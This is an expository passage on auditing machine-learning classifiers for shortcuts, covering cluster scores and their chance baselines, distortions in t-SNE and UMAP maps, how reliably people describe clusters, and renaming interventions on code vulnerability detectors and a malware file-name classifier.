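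Auditors could estimate the total number of shortcuts in a dataset from the overlap between two audits, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one audit found 300 shortcuts, another found 200, and 100 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 300 × 200 / 100 = 600. This assumes that a shortcut found in one audit is no more likely than the others to be found in the second. But two audits that rely on people looking at photographs will tend to find the same conspicuous objects and miss the same compression traces, so the estimate would probably be too low.

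## How far cluster scores, maps and human reviewers can be trusted

Audits can also turn up false leads, because a group of examples may look meaningful without reflecting anything the network relies on. Auditors judge clusters by their scores, how they look on a map and what people see in their members, all of which can mislead.

### Homogeneity and the number of clusters

Splitting a cluster can never lower homogeneity, because the pieces are on average at least as pure as the whole. Rosenberg and Hirschberg point out that putting every example in its own cluster gives a perfect score of 1, since no cluster mixes classes, but reveals nothing about the data.

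The effect starts well before that extreme. In the earlier example of 10 malicious and 10 benign files, an algorithm could ignore the files' contents and assign them at random to clusters of equal size.

| Number of clusters | Files in each | Average homogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 |

In clusters of two, for example, the second file has the same class as the first 9 times out of 19, so 47% of the clusters are pure by chance.

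Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, found the same pattern in a closely related score. They generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters and compared them with a fixed "true" grouping. The average score rose with the number of clusters, most noticeably when there were few points per cluster, so a random clustering with seven clusters would tend to score higher than a random one with three.

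Rosenberg and Hirschberg's remedy is to pair homogeneity with completeness, which is high when all the members of a class are in the same cluster. This doesn't suit an auditor, who wants a class to split into several groups. If the 9,051 clusters of file names were equally large, their completeness would be only about 0.07, but this low score wouldn't be a fault in the clustering.

Correcting for chance makes more sense here. Vinh and colleagues calculate the average score that random clusterings with the same cluster sizes would get, and then rescale:

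adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

Random clusterings now average 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) instead counts the information needed to describe how the clusters and classes overlap, which the usual formula leaves out. Its measure gives 0 when every object has its own group. Like homogeneity, it divides by the entropy of the true classes alone.

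For the file names, the correction hardly matters. With two classes and clusters that aren't tiny, the chance level of homogeneity is roughly

(number of clusters − 1) / (2 × number of examples × ln 2 × H(class))

which comes to about 0.02 for 9,051 clusters and 318,124 clustered names. The adjusted score is 0.914 instead of 0.916.

How noise is handled matters much more. Nguyen and colleagues left out the 32% of names that HDBSCAN could not place. Homogeneity would have been 0.66 if they had counted these names as one large cluster and 0.94 if they had counted each as its own cluster. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore also report how much of the data it covers and what happened to the rest.

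### Why training makes clusters pure

The bigger problem with the 0.916 is circular reasoning. Training adjusts the network until its final layer can separate the classes, so the auditor finds them separated in the penultimate layer whether the network has learned to recognise malware, a naming habit or thousands of individual names.

The homogeneity score may add little information. If the network classified 99% of the clustered training names correctly, sorting those names into just two groups, "predicted malicious" and "predicted benign", would give a homogeneity of about 0.92. Nguyen and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training names, so it's unclear how realistic this example is. But any network that fits its training data well should get a high score, so a high score isn't evidence for or against a shortcut.

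### Controls for a cluster audit

Several controls would make the scores easier to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues report none of them, although most would have needed only the data they already had.

**Held-out data.** Clustering the embeddings of test names would remove the effect of memorising individual training names. Based on the network's recall on the test set, sorting the test names by its predictions alone would give a homogeneity of about 0.70. Clusters would have to score above this baseline to contain information about the class that the predictions don't.

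An auditor can test for memorisation by shuffling the labels before training, training the same kind of network on them and clustering its embeddings. Since there is nothing real to learn, any purity in the training clusters above chance must come from memorisation. Copies of the same name should get the same shuffled label, or the network couldn't memorise them. Nguyen and colleagues trained for only ten passes through the data, which may be too few to memorise hundreds of thousands of random labels. If so, the score would stay low, and memorisation would be a less likely explanation for the 0.916. Shuffling the labels after clustering takes much less computation but only measures the chance level.

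The audited network's clusters can be compared with those from an untrained network or a general-purpose one. Names that share an ending will probably be close together even in a network with random weights. If the fake backup names form a cluster there too, the cluster reflects how similar the names are, not what the audited network learned about malware. The audited network may still use the pattern, but the cluster isn't evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison by clustering raw pixels, and the result depended on how many digits they had marked. A general-purpose network can reveal groups that the audited network's embeddings don't separate clearly, as GEORGE's results on blond men showed.

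Training starts from random weights and k-means from random centres, so some clusters may not appear again in another run. An auditor can train the network several times and measure how well the clusterings agree. scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation* warns against using scores that are not adjusted for chance, because they tend to rise with the number of clusters even when the clusters are random. Two common adjusted scores are the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of examples that both clusterings put together or both keep apart, and adjusted mutual information, which measures how much one clustering reveals about the other. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) recommends adjusted mutual information when the reference clustering is unbalanced and has small clusters, as is usually the case when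 looking for a rare shortcut.

A cluster that passes all these tests is real and stable, but it may still be a malware family.

### Maps that exaggerate

Auditors often draw their maps with UMAP or with an older method called t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). t-SNE first works out how strongly each point i counts every other point j as a neighbour:

weight(j for i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

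Here d is the distance in the original data, and k runs over all the other points. The method chooses σᵢ separately for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their new neighbour weights match the original ones as closely as possible.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the weights in this formula, because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor. The possible maps therefore don't change either.

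If the squared distance is 1 between members of the same group and 9 between members of different groups, the distances are 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the silhouette score to 0.004. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map.

Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any clustered dataset, an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters can produce nearly the same t-SNE map. They built one for measurements of 2,638 single cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original. A wide gap on a t-SNE map therefore doesn't show that the groups are far apart in the embeddings.

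They found other weaknesses too:

- When all the points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes can produce completely different maps. The researchers started with 200 equidistant points, altered the squared distances by about 1%, and obtained several strikingly different pictures.
- A single extra point can destroy the clusters on a map. t-SNE separated two high-dimensional groups correctly until the researchers added one point at the centre of the data.
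- t-SNE can't draw one point far away from all the others, however extreme it is. In practice, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters.

Many of these examples are deliberately constructed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. But embeddings with a thousand dimensions are the kind of data in which distances tend to be nearly equal. The impostor dataset kept the order of each point's neighbours, so its map correctly showed which points were closest to each other and was misleading only about how much closer they were.

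The proofs apply to t-SNE, but the file-name map used UMAP. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) cover both in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They calculated where a map would place an extra point as it moved steadily from the centre of one group to the centre of another, and found that its position on the map can jump suddenly.

These jumps can make overlapping groups look well separated and can break data without any groups into small false clusters. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping groups and mapped them with t-SNE. With a perplexity of 50, points from the overlap moved to the edges of two tight clusters, while with a perplexity of 5 the map broke into many small pieces.

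Liu and colleagues also mapped an image network's embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs. Some images that the network found ambiguous appeared inside well-separated clusters, which hid their ambiguity. This is a serious problem for an audit, because ambiguous examples are often the informative ones. For example, a malicious file without the usual naming pattern might lie between two groups in the embeddings but look like a typical member of one of them on the map. Liu and colleagues suggest a diagnostic score that measures how far a point moves on the map when its input changes moderately. Images with high scores tended to be the misleadingly placed ones.

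### What the maps are still good for

Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025) and report that analysts frequently use these maps to study how clusters relate to each other, although the distances between clusters are often wrong. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that the relative sizes of clusters may also be wrong. It proposes mapping each cluster separately, then arranging the clusters so that the distances between them stay in proportion. The 2026 version of Jeon and colleagues' paper recommends densMAP and UMATO, which preserve distances better.

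The maps are much better at showing that groups exist. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites research that found UMAP and t-SNE the most suitable methods for identifying clusters. Earlier proofs also guarantee that t-SNE will show round, well-separated clusters when the data has them. A map is therefore a reasonable way to decide which examples to read first. Colouring the points by a suspected mark, such as the file extension, quickly shows whether similar names share it. The auditor can then look up each example's nearest neighbours in the original embeddings, and redraw the map with other settings to see which groups remain.

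Clustering the embeddings is also safer than clustering the map. Nguyen and colleagues did this, so distortions in their map can't have affected their clusters. GEORGE clusters UMAP's output, so any false groups UMAP creates could affect its results. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises against trusting anything found with UMAP until an experiment confirms it.

Even an undistorted map can leave out most of the data. The file-name map showed every 50th name, or about 9,400 dots. Roughly 6,400 of those dots were spread across 9,051 clusters, so the average cluster had less than one dot. The large malicious groups were visible, but a naming pattern shared by only 35 files would not have been.

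### Do people notice a shortcut nobody told them about?

Someone still has to look at the examples and suspect a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a network's decisions help people do this. They marked one class of images with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classified a network as "shortcut" if adding the mark to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every mark.

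The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess a classifier of dog breeds. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups that there might be shortcuts. Each participant saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the classifier's predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

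| What participants saw | Not told, normal network | Not told, shortcut network | Told, normal network | Told, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only one group had a median below 3 for the shortcut network. Its members knew that there might be shortcuts and saw scores for how much the network relied on concepts chosen in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective when people don't know what to look for.

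Among people who weren't told about shortcuts, heatmaps and concept scores seem to have raised slightly more doubt about the shortcut network. People who saw either kind of explanation rated their willingness to recommend the shortcut network at 3 and the normal one at 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a 3 probably wouldn't stop people from using the network, and these ratings don't show whether they could name its shortcut.

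Heatmaps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog classifier, four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 when the network relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 when it didn't. So an auditor who uses heatmaps to interpret a cluster may see a conspicuous mark highlighted even if the network ignores it.

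*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But the score measures whether an explanation contains the necessary information, which a person may still overlook.

### Do people describe the groups correctly?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to a cluster audit than that study, whose participants did not look at clusters. It tested "slice discovery" tools, which cluster embeddings while taking the network's errors into account, to find groups of similar examples that the network often gets wrong.

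The network detected objects in everyday photographs. Johnson and colleagues used two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group held-out photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They also made groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison, which brought the total to 60 groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at 12 groups each, without knowing where the groups came from. They saw the top 20 images from each group and described in words where they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

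The researchers then checked the descriptions on a wider sample of photographs. They used CLIP to find images that might match each description, confirmed the matches by hand and measured how often the network detected the object. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

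| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was too small to rule out chance. The two tools' groups were equally easy to describe, but the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct much more often.

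How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (correlation 0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two tools.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose the network detects broccoli in 70% of the photographs that contain it, and also in 70% of the 200 that show it on pizza. It misses 60 of those 200. If a tool groups 20 of the 60, the group is coherent, and a reviewer who sees it is likely to conclude, wrongly, that pizza confuses the network.

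An ordinary cluster audit avoids this problem because it doesn't select errors, but it has a similar one. An auditor who reads only the members of a cluster can't see how common their shared feature is elsewhere. Several participants asked to see more images for this reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve examples that might contradict a description. In a file-name audit, an auditor could search the whole collection for names with the suspected pattern and check how the network classifies them.

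People also disagreed about what they saw. Three of the 15 students looked at each of the 40 groups from the two tools. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%. With so few students, these percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that one person's reading of a cluster isn't enough.

### Descriptions written by language models

Using a language model to write the descriptions would save time, but the model can be wrong too. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine-written descriptions of such groups were often nonsensical. The descriptions in Kuhn and colleagues' study were much better for clusters that contained the shortcut. For example, the descriptions from all three language models mentioned Chinese writing on the cartons.

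The same models also produced suggestions for all three clusters without the known shortcut. Some are easy to dismiss, such as "the presence of skin in the image" for photographs of skin lesions. Others are more plausible. One model's suggestion was that the network was focusing on hairs on the skin, which is the sort of shortcut an auditor might expect, but nothing in the description shows whether it is true.

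People did well in Kuhn and colleagues' user study, but they only had to recognise a shortcut among prepared descriptions. Johnson and colleagues' participants had to come up with the description themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues' had to become suspicious without a hint. The results are therefore compatible. People can usually tell that a hospital tag is a bad reason to diagnose arthritis once someone points it out, but they are much less reliable at noticing the tag or working out whether the network uses it.

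Auditors could measure their own false-alarm rate by mixing the real clusters with decoys, such as random groups of files from the same class. They should test any language model that writes descriptions in the same way. The random errors in Johnson and colleagues' study were decoys of this kind, and people still found descriptions that fitted almost nine of the 20 images on average.

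## Interventions: renaming things to see whether the model relies on names

Even an accurate description of a cluster is only a hypothesis about the network. Features often occur together, so if malicious files with random names also tend to have long names, their cluster looks the same whether the network responds to the randomness or the length. An intervention, the last step of a cluster audit, can separate the two, because the auditor changes only one of them and compares the network's scores:

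effect of the edit = average of (score after the edit − score before it)

If the effect is near zero, the network probably doesn't rely on the mark for these examples. If the effect is large, the network relies on the mark or on something else the edit changed.

Source code suits such tests unusually well because renaming variables consistently doesn't change what a program does. A function with a security flaw still has that flaw after its variables are renamed, so its correct label stays the same. Editing a photograph or a film review might change the correct label.

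### Functions called "good" and "bad"

Developers of flaw-detecting classifiers often use Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each test case has a flawed version and a repaired one, whose function names often contain "bad" and "good" respectively. A classifier can therefore score well by relying on these names instead of detecting flaws. Juliet is still in use, for example in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026).

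In *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, Germano, Vieira and colleagues (2025) replaced the revealing names with neutral ones such as FUN0 and VAR0, and deleted the comments, which pointed out the flaws. Two patterns still distinguished the sound files from the flawed ones. Functions declared "static void" appeared in 99.7% of the sound files and 8.3% of the flawed ones. A function that only called other functions appeared in 99.6% of the sound files and 0.01% of the flawed ones.

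They trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on data with these two giveaways. It was 99.6% accurate on similar data but only 63.0% once they removed the giveaways. It still caught 99.6% of the flawed code, but little more than half of what it flagged was flawed. The giveaways had marked files without flaws, so once they were gone, the model flagged nearly everything.

A second network, trained without the giveaways, was 98.5% accurate on cleaned data. This shows that a classifier can do well on Juliet without these shortcuts, but not that it has learned what makes code insecure. Algorithms generated Juliet's test cases, so a random split probably puts near-copies in both the training and the test set. Also, Germano and colleagues looked for other giveaways only by comparing files by eye.

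*ROMEO* (2021) describes a check for such leaks. Its classifier takes Juliet programs that a compiler has translated into low-level instructions. One of Juliet's flaw types is a suspicious comment, and compilers discard comments, so nothing in the translated program can legitimately reveal this flaw. Always answering "no flaw" would be right for 80.6% of these cases, so a score well above that would have exposed a leak. The classifier was right for 77.4% of them, compared with 96.9% of the whole test set.

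### PerturbVar: giving code the other class's names

Functions in real programs aren't labelled "good" and "bad", but their variable names can still differ between classes. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) give the example of a function from the video software FFmpeg that can leak memory. CodeBERT gave it a 95% probability of being flawed. When they renamed its variables from "s", "nbits" and "inverse" to "out1", "dst0" and "out0", the probability fell to 23%, although the leak remained. On a map of the embeddings, the function moved from the flawed cluster to the sound one.

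Their test, PerturbVar, does this systematically:

1. Count how often each variable name occurs in flawed and in sound training functions.
2. For each class, rank the names that occur only in that class by frequency.
3. Replace the variable names in every test function with names drawn at random from the top of the opposite class's list.
4. Compare the F1 score with the score on the original functions.

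Rahman and colleagues call a feature spurious if replacing it changes the network's prediction without changing the program's behaviour. The replacements must come from the training data, which ensures that the network has seen the new names before.

The experiments covered three code models and two datasets. Devign has 27,318 functions from two projects, about half of them flawed. Big-Vul has 188,636 functions from many projects, about 6% of them flawed. The table shows F1 scores.

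| Model and dataset | Original names | Random names | Opposite class, top 100 | Opposite class, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

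Replacing names with random ones lowered scores by at most 4 points, while using the opposite class's five most common names lowered them by up to 20. The small loss from random names suggests that the models hardly need informative names to reach their usual scores. But names can still mislead them, as the planted actors misled the film-review classifiers.

The Big-Vul results are stronger evidence than the Devign results. According to published counts, between 46% and 53% of Devign's functions are flawed, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.63 to 0.69, at least as high as that of any model in the table. A model that flagged more functions could therefore get worse without its F1 falling. On Big-Vul, flagging every function would give an F1 of only 0.11.

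Rahman and colleagues also inserted calls to library functions typical of the opposite class, in code that never runs. F1 fell to between 0.09 and 0.11 on Big-Vul, no better than flagging everything as vulnerable. Inserting random code that never runs lowered F1 by at most 2 points.

To reduce dependence on names, they combined each test function with names from 40 training functions and averaged the predictions. This raised F1 on the hardest renaming test by 1 to 6 points, but the scores remained below those on unaltered code.

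### What word counts can tell an auditor

A much simpler experiment tests how well a classifier does with word counts alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained one on how often each word occurred in a function, ignoring word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column below shows the result of labelling every function as flawed, assuming that the test sets have the same share of flawed functions as the full datasets.

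| Dataset and measure | Leading model | Word counts | Call everything flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Classifiers based on word counts do very well on Big-Vul but learn almost nothing useful on DiverseVul. On Big-Vul, they far outperform the code models that Rahman and colleagues tested, which had F1 scores below 0.4. The two groups probably prepared the data differently, and these scores can depend heavily on preparation.

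Risse and colleagues also examined 300 functions labelled as flawed and found that only 151 actually were. In all 151, recognising the flaw required information from outside the function. For example, a function may divide by a number it receives from elsewhere, which is dangerous only if that number can be zero. For 82 of 90 supposedly sound functions, they could also think of a context that would make the function flawed.

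They conclude that shortcuts are the only plausible explanation for high scores on these datasets. That seems slightly too strong, because some code is riskier than other code even if nobody can be certain about a particular function. They acknowledge they haven't proved that the leading models use the same clues as the word counter.

### Removing the flaw and keeping the names

Renaming tests check whether a prediction stays the same when it should. A classifier that ignored its input would pass them, so an auditor also needs changes that should alter the prediction. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) presents VIPer, a framework that makes both types of change.

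Suppose a program reserves 10 bytes of memory and then writes 40 bytes into it. Changing the 10 to 9 preserves the flaw, so a detector's prediction should stay the same, but changing it to 40 removes the flaw, so the prediction should change. Das and colleagues made such changes for ten types of flaw and tested five detectors on SARD, the larger collection that includes Juliet.

The detectors' predictions were stable largely because the detectors weren't responding to the flaws. On average, only about 2% of the changes that preserved a flaw altered the prediction, but about 84% of the changes that removed a flaw also left the prediction unaltered. One detector, LineVul, never changed its prediction when the flaw was removed.

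Replacing names with neutral placeholders cut LineVul's precision by more than 67% but barely changed its recall. LineVul started flagging many sound functions, much as Germano and colleagues' network did without its giveaways. It had probably relied on names containing "good" to classify those functions as sound. Another detector, SySeVR, lost only 6.7% of its precision. SySeVR already replaces names with placeholders before training, so the renamed code was closer to its training data.

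In their work on VIPer, Das and colleagues also inserted a condition that can never be true, "if(0==1) return;", at the start of each function. Recall fell by 29% for one detector and 21% for another. They then found 326 SARD files in which a similar impossible condition repaired a flaw. The detectors may have learned to treat such conditions as a sign of a repair.

### Renaming within and across projects

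If names are shortcuts tied to one project, removing them should hurt a classifier on that project and could help it on others. The results in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (Chiu, 2026) seem to fit this prediction. Chiu trained logistic regressions on Devign and replaced every name in the test functions with the same placeholder. The table shows average precision for a random split of both Devign projects and for training on FFmpeg and testing on QEMU.

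| What the classifier reads | Random split, original | Random split, renamed | New project, original | New project, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the code | 0.634 | 0.525 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| Five measurements, such as length | 0.638 | 0.550 | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.642 | 0.549 | 0.436 | 0.458 |

The second row undermines Chiu's suggestion that renaming helps on a new project by removing project-specific names. The classifier in that row uses only five measurements: the number of lines, tokens and parameters, the complexity, and the depth of nesting. None of these should depend on what the variables are called, yet this classifier lost 0.088 on the random split, compared with 0.109 for the one that uses words. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from something other than names. Chiu's program replaced text without analysing the code's structure, so it may have altered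 more than it should have.

The improvement on the new project is also hard to interpret. About 42.6% of the QEMU functions are flawed, so ranking them at random would give an average precision of about 0.426. None of the original classifiers did much better.

### UNMASK: finding candidates and then testing them

Most of the experiments so far began with a suspicion that the model relied on names. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for text classifiers, also searches for possible shortcuts. Its main test used pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

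1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false. After removing duplicates and repairing or discarding faulty programs, UNMASK reduced 625 proposals to 172.
2. Statistical tests look for patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.
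3. UNMASK finds examples that have a pattern but not its usual label. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often for them than for examples without the pattern.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The one-line program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If an edit fails, the first model tries again.
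5. UNMASK measures how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label. The drop must be statistically significant and larger than 3 percentage points.

The table shows five of the ten patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average change after removal | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
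|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

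All ten patterns passed step 3 for both classifiers. An auditor who stopped there would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on all ten, but the edits confirmed only six. This is good evidence that looking at natural counterexamples can't replace an intervention.

However, "no" in the table doesn't always mean the classifier ignores the pattern. The last pattern had the strongest association with its label, and removing it changed the probability about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

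Ravuru and Srivastava also tried two collections of film reviews, where the statistical step selected words such as "superb" and "stupid". They could test 13 of these patterns, and none passed the final step. They had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should recognise. An edited review still has to be positive or negative, so the classifier can use its other sentiment words. The result also supports the method, since it suggests that rewriting a text doesn't by itself change the predictions much.

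For detecting toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed. Removing mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. An insult is a reasonable clue that a comment is toxic, though, so someone still has to judge whether a confirmed pattern is a shortcut.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. If a comment had several of the patterns, the edit removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on that pattern's effect. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT. In a check of 100 accepted edits to the sentence pairs, 94 kept the correct label.

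The one-line programs can then label the training examples by pattern. Retraining BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy on the comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% achieved earlier with hand-made labels.

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into such a program, which excludes many differences of style and topic. But a pattern like "random letters followed by .exe" would fit easily. An auditor could therefore take candidate patterns from clusters instead of from a language model and test them in much the same way.

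### Does renaming just make the input strange?

Renaming might worsen any classifier's performance, even if the classifier doesn't depend on a shortcut. Names can carry real information. For example, a variable called "buffer_size" helps a human reviewer know what to check. The renamed code may also be unlike any code the network was trained on.

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily one can overestimate a model's reliance on names. On Big-Vul, the code model CodeT5+ had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 94.6%. Replacing names with random 12-letter ones, removing the comments and tidying the layout together reduced this to 50.7%, no better than guessing. Changing only the layout reduced it to about 59%, so spaces and line breaks accounted for at least 35 of the 44 points lost. Someone who ran only the combined test might have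 attributed the whole drop to names.

They also weighted each altered version by how plausible a language model found it, so that bizarre code counted for less:

weighted accuracy = sum of (accuracy on a version × weight of that version)

The weights add up to 1. CodeT5+ scored 59.1% on this measure, so strange-looking code can't explain most of its losses.

Comparing several kinds of replacement name also helps test whether the model fails because the new names are strange. If so, random names should do at least as much damage as familiar names from the opposite class, but in PerturbVar they did much less. Similarly, *NameTrap* (2026), which studied attacks on AI coding agents, reports average attack success rates of 31.1% for deliberately chosen names, 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Another control would be to swap in typical names from the same class, which would disturb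 the code about as much as names from the opposite class but wouldn't point to the wrong answer.

Researchers also need to verify that only the names have changed. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes checks that renamed programs still compile and are otherwise equivalent to the originals. One test also required inserting code, so the researchers inserted code that never runs to estimate the effect of the insertion itself.

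Retraining on renamed data can show whether the lost accuracy was avoidable. If a new network does well on renamed code, the code contains enough other information, and the original network relied on names unnecessarily. If the new network also does badly, the names may have carried information that isn't available elsewhere. Imgrund and colleagues did the equivalent for layout by retraining LineVul on uniformly formatted code. Its balanced accuracy rose from about 58% to 68% on reformatted code and from 50% to 64% on a separate dataset.

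The improvement on separate data matters because a network can adapt to the particular change it was trained on. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) notes that earlier studies consistently found improvements on test data altered in the same way as the training data. A retrained network should therefore also be tested on changes that were not in its training data.

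### The "backup program" cluster, from suspicion to verdict

Nguyen and colleagues found a cluster of fake backup programs with names like qzkx_backup.exe (a made-up example). Their audit did not establish which part of the name matters or whether that part is a legitimate clue, so this cluster would suit an intervention.

1. **Write the pattern as a search rule.** Apply it to the whole collection, including the names that HDBSCAN labelled as noise, and check how the classifier scores any benign files that match.
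2. **Choose the edits and the threshold in advance.** Use test names that the classifier didn't train on. The file itself doesn't change when its name does, so its correct label stays the same.
3. **Change one part at a time.** Replace the random letters with a readable word of the same length, and separately replace "backup" with another ordinary word. As a control, replace the random letters with different random letters.
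4. **Add the suspected part to benign names.** Compare the result with adding a readable word, since any addition makes the name longer.
5. **Look at the embeddings again.** If the edited names leave the cluster but their scores barely change, the pattern explains the cluster but not the classifications.

Suppose the average scores for "malicious" came out like this (all the numbers are invented):

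| Name | Average score |
|---|---|
| qzkx_backup.exe | 0.97 |
| wvtr_backup.exe | 0.96 |
| qzkx_viewer.exe | 0.91 |
| blue_backup.exe | 0.34 |
| report.exe (benign) | 0.08 |
| blue_report.exe (benign) | 0.12 |
| qzkx_report.exe (benign) | 0.71 |

The classifier would then be relying mainly on the random letters. Replacing them with a readable word lowers the score by 0.63, while replacing them with other random letters lowers it by 0.01. Adding random letters to benign names raises the score by 0.59 more than adding a readable word does. The word "backup" has little effect on the score, although a person would probably notice it first.

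The auditor can also estimate how much the test score depends on the random letters in these names. If 500 of the 84,086 malicious test files had such names, and the classifier would miss all of them without the random letters, its recall would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. This template alone couldn't explain the high F1 score, although random letters in other names might matter more.

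As a further check, the auditor would retrain the classifier after replacing random prefixes with the same placeholder in both classes, because replacing them only in malicious names would create a new shortcut. If the retrained classifier still recognised the malicious files, the original had not needed the letters in the prefixes.

The final step is to find out where the random prefix comes from. The auditor could run some of the malware on an isolated computer, see what names it gives its files, and compare those names with names from infected machines. The prefix is a real clue if the malware creates it, but a shortcut if it appears only in copies that people uploaded to VirusTotal.
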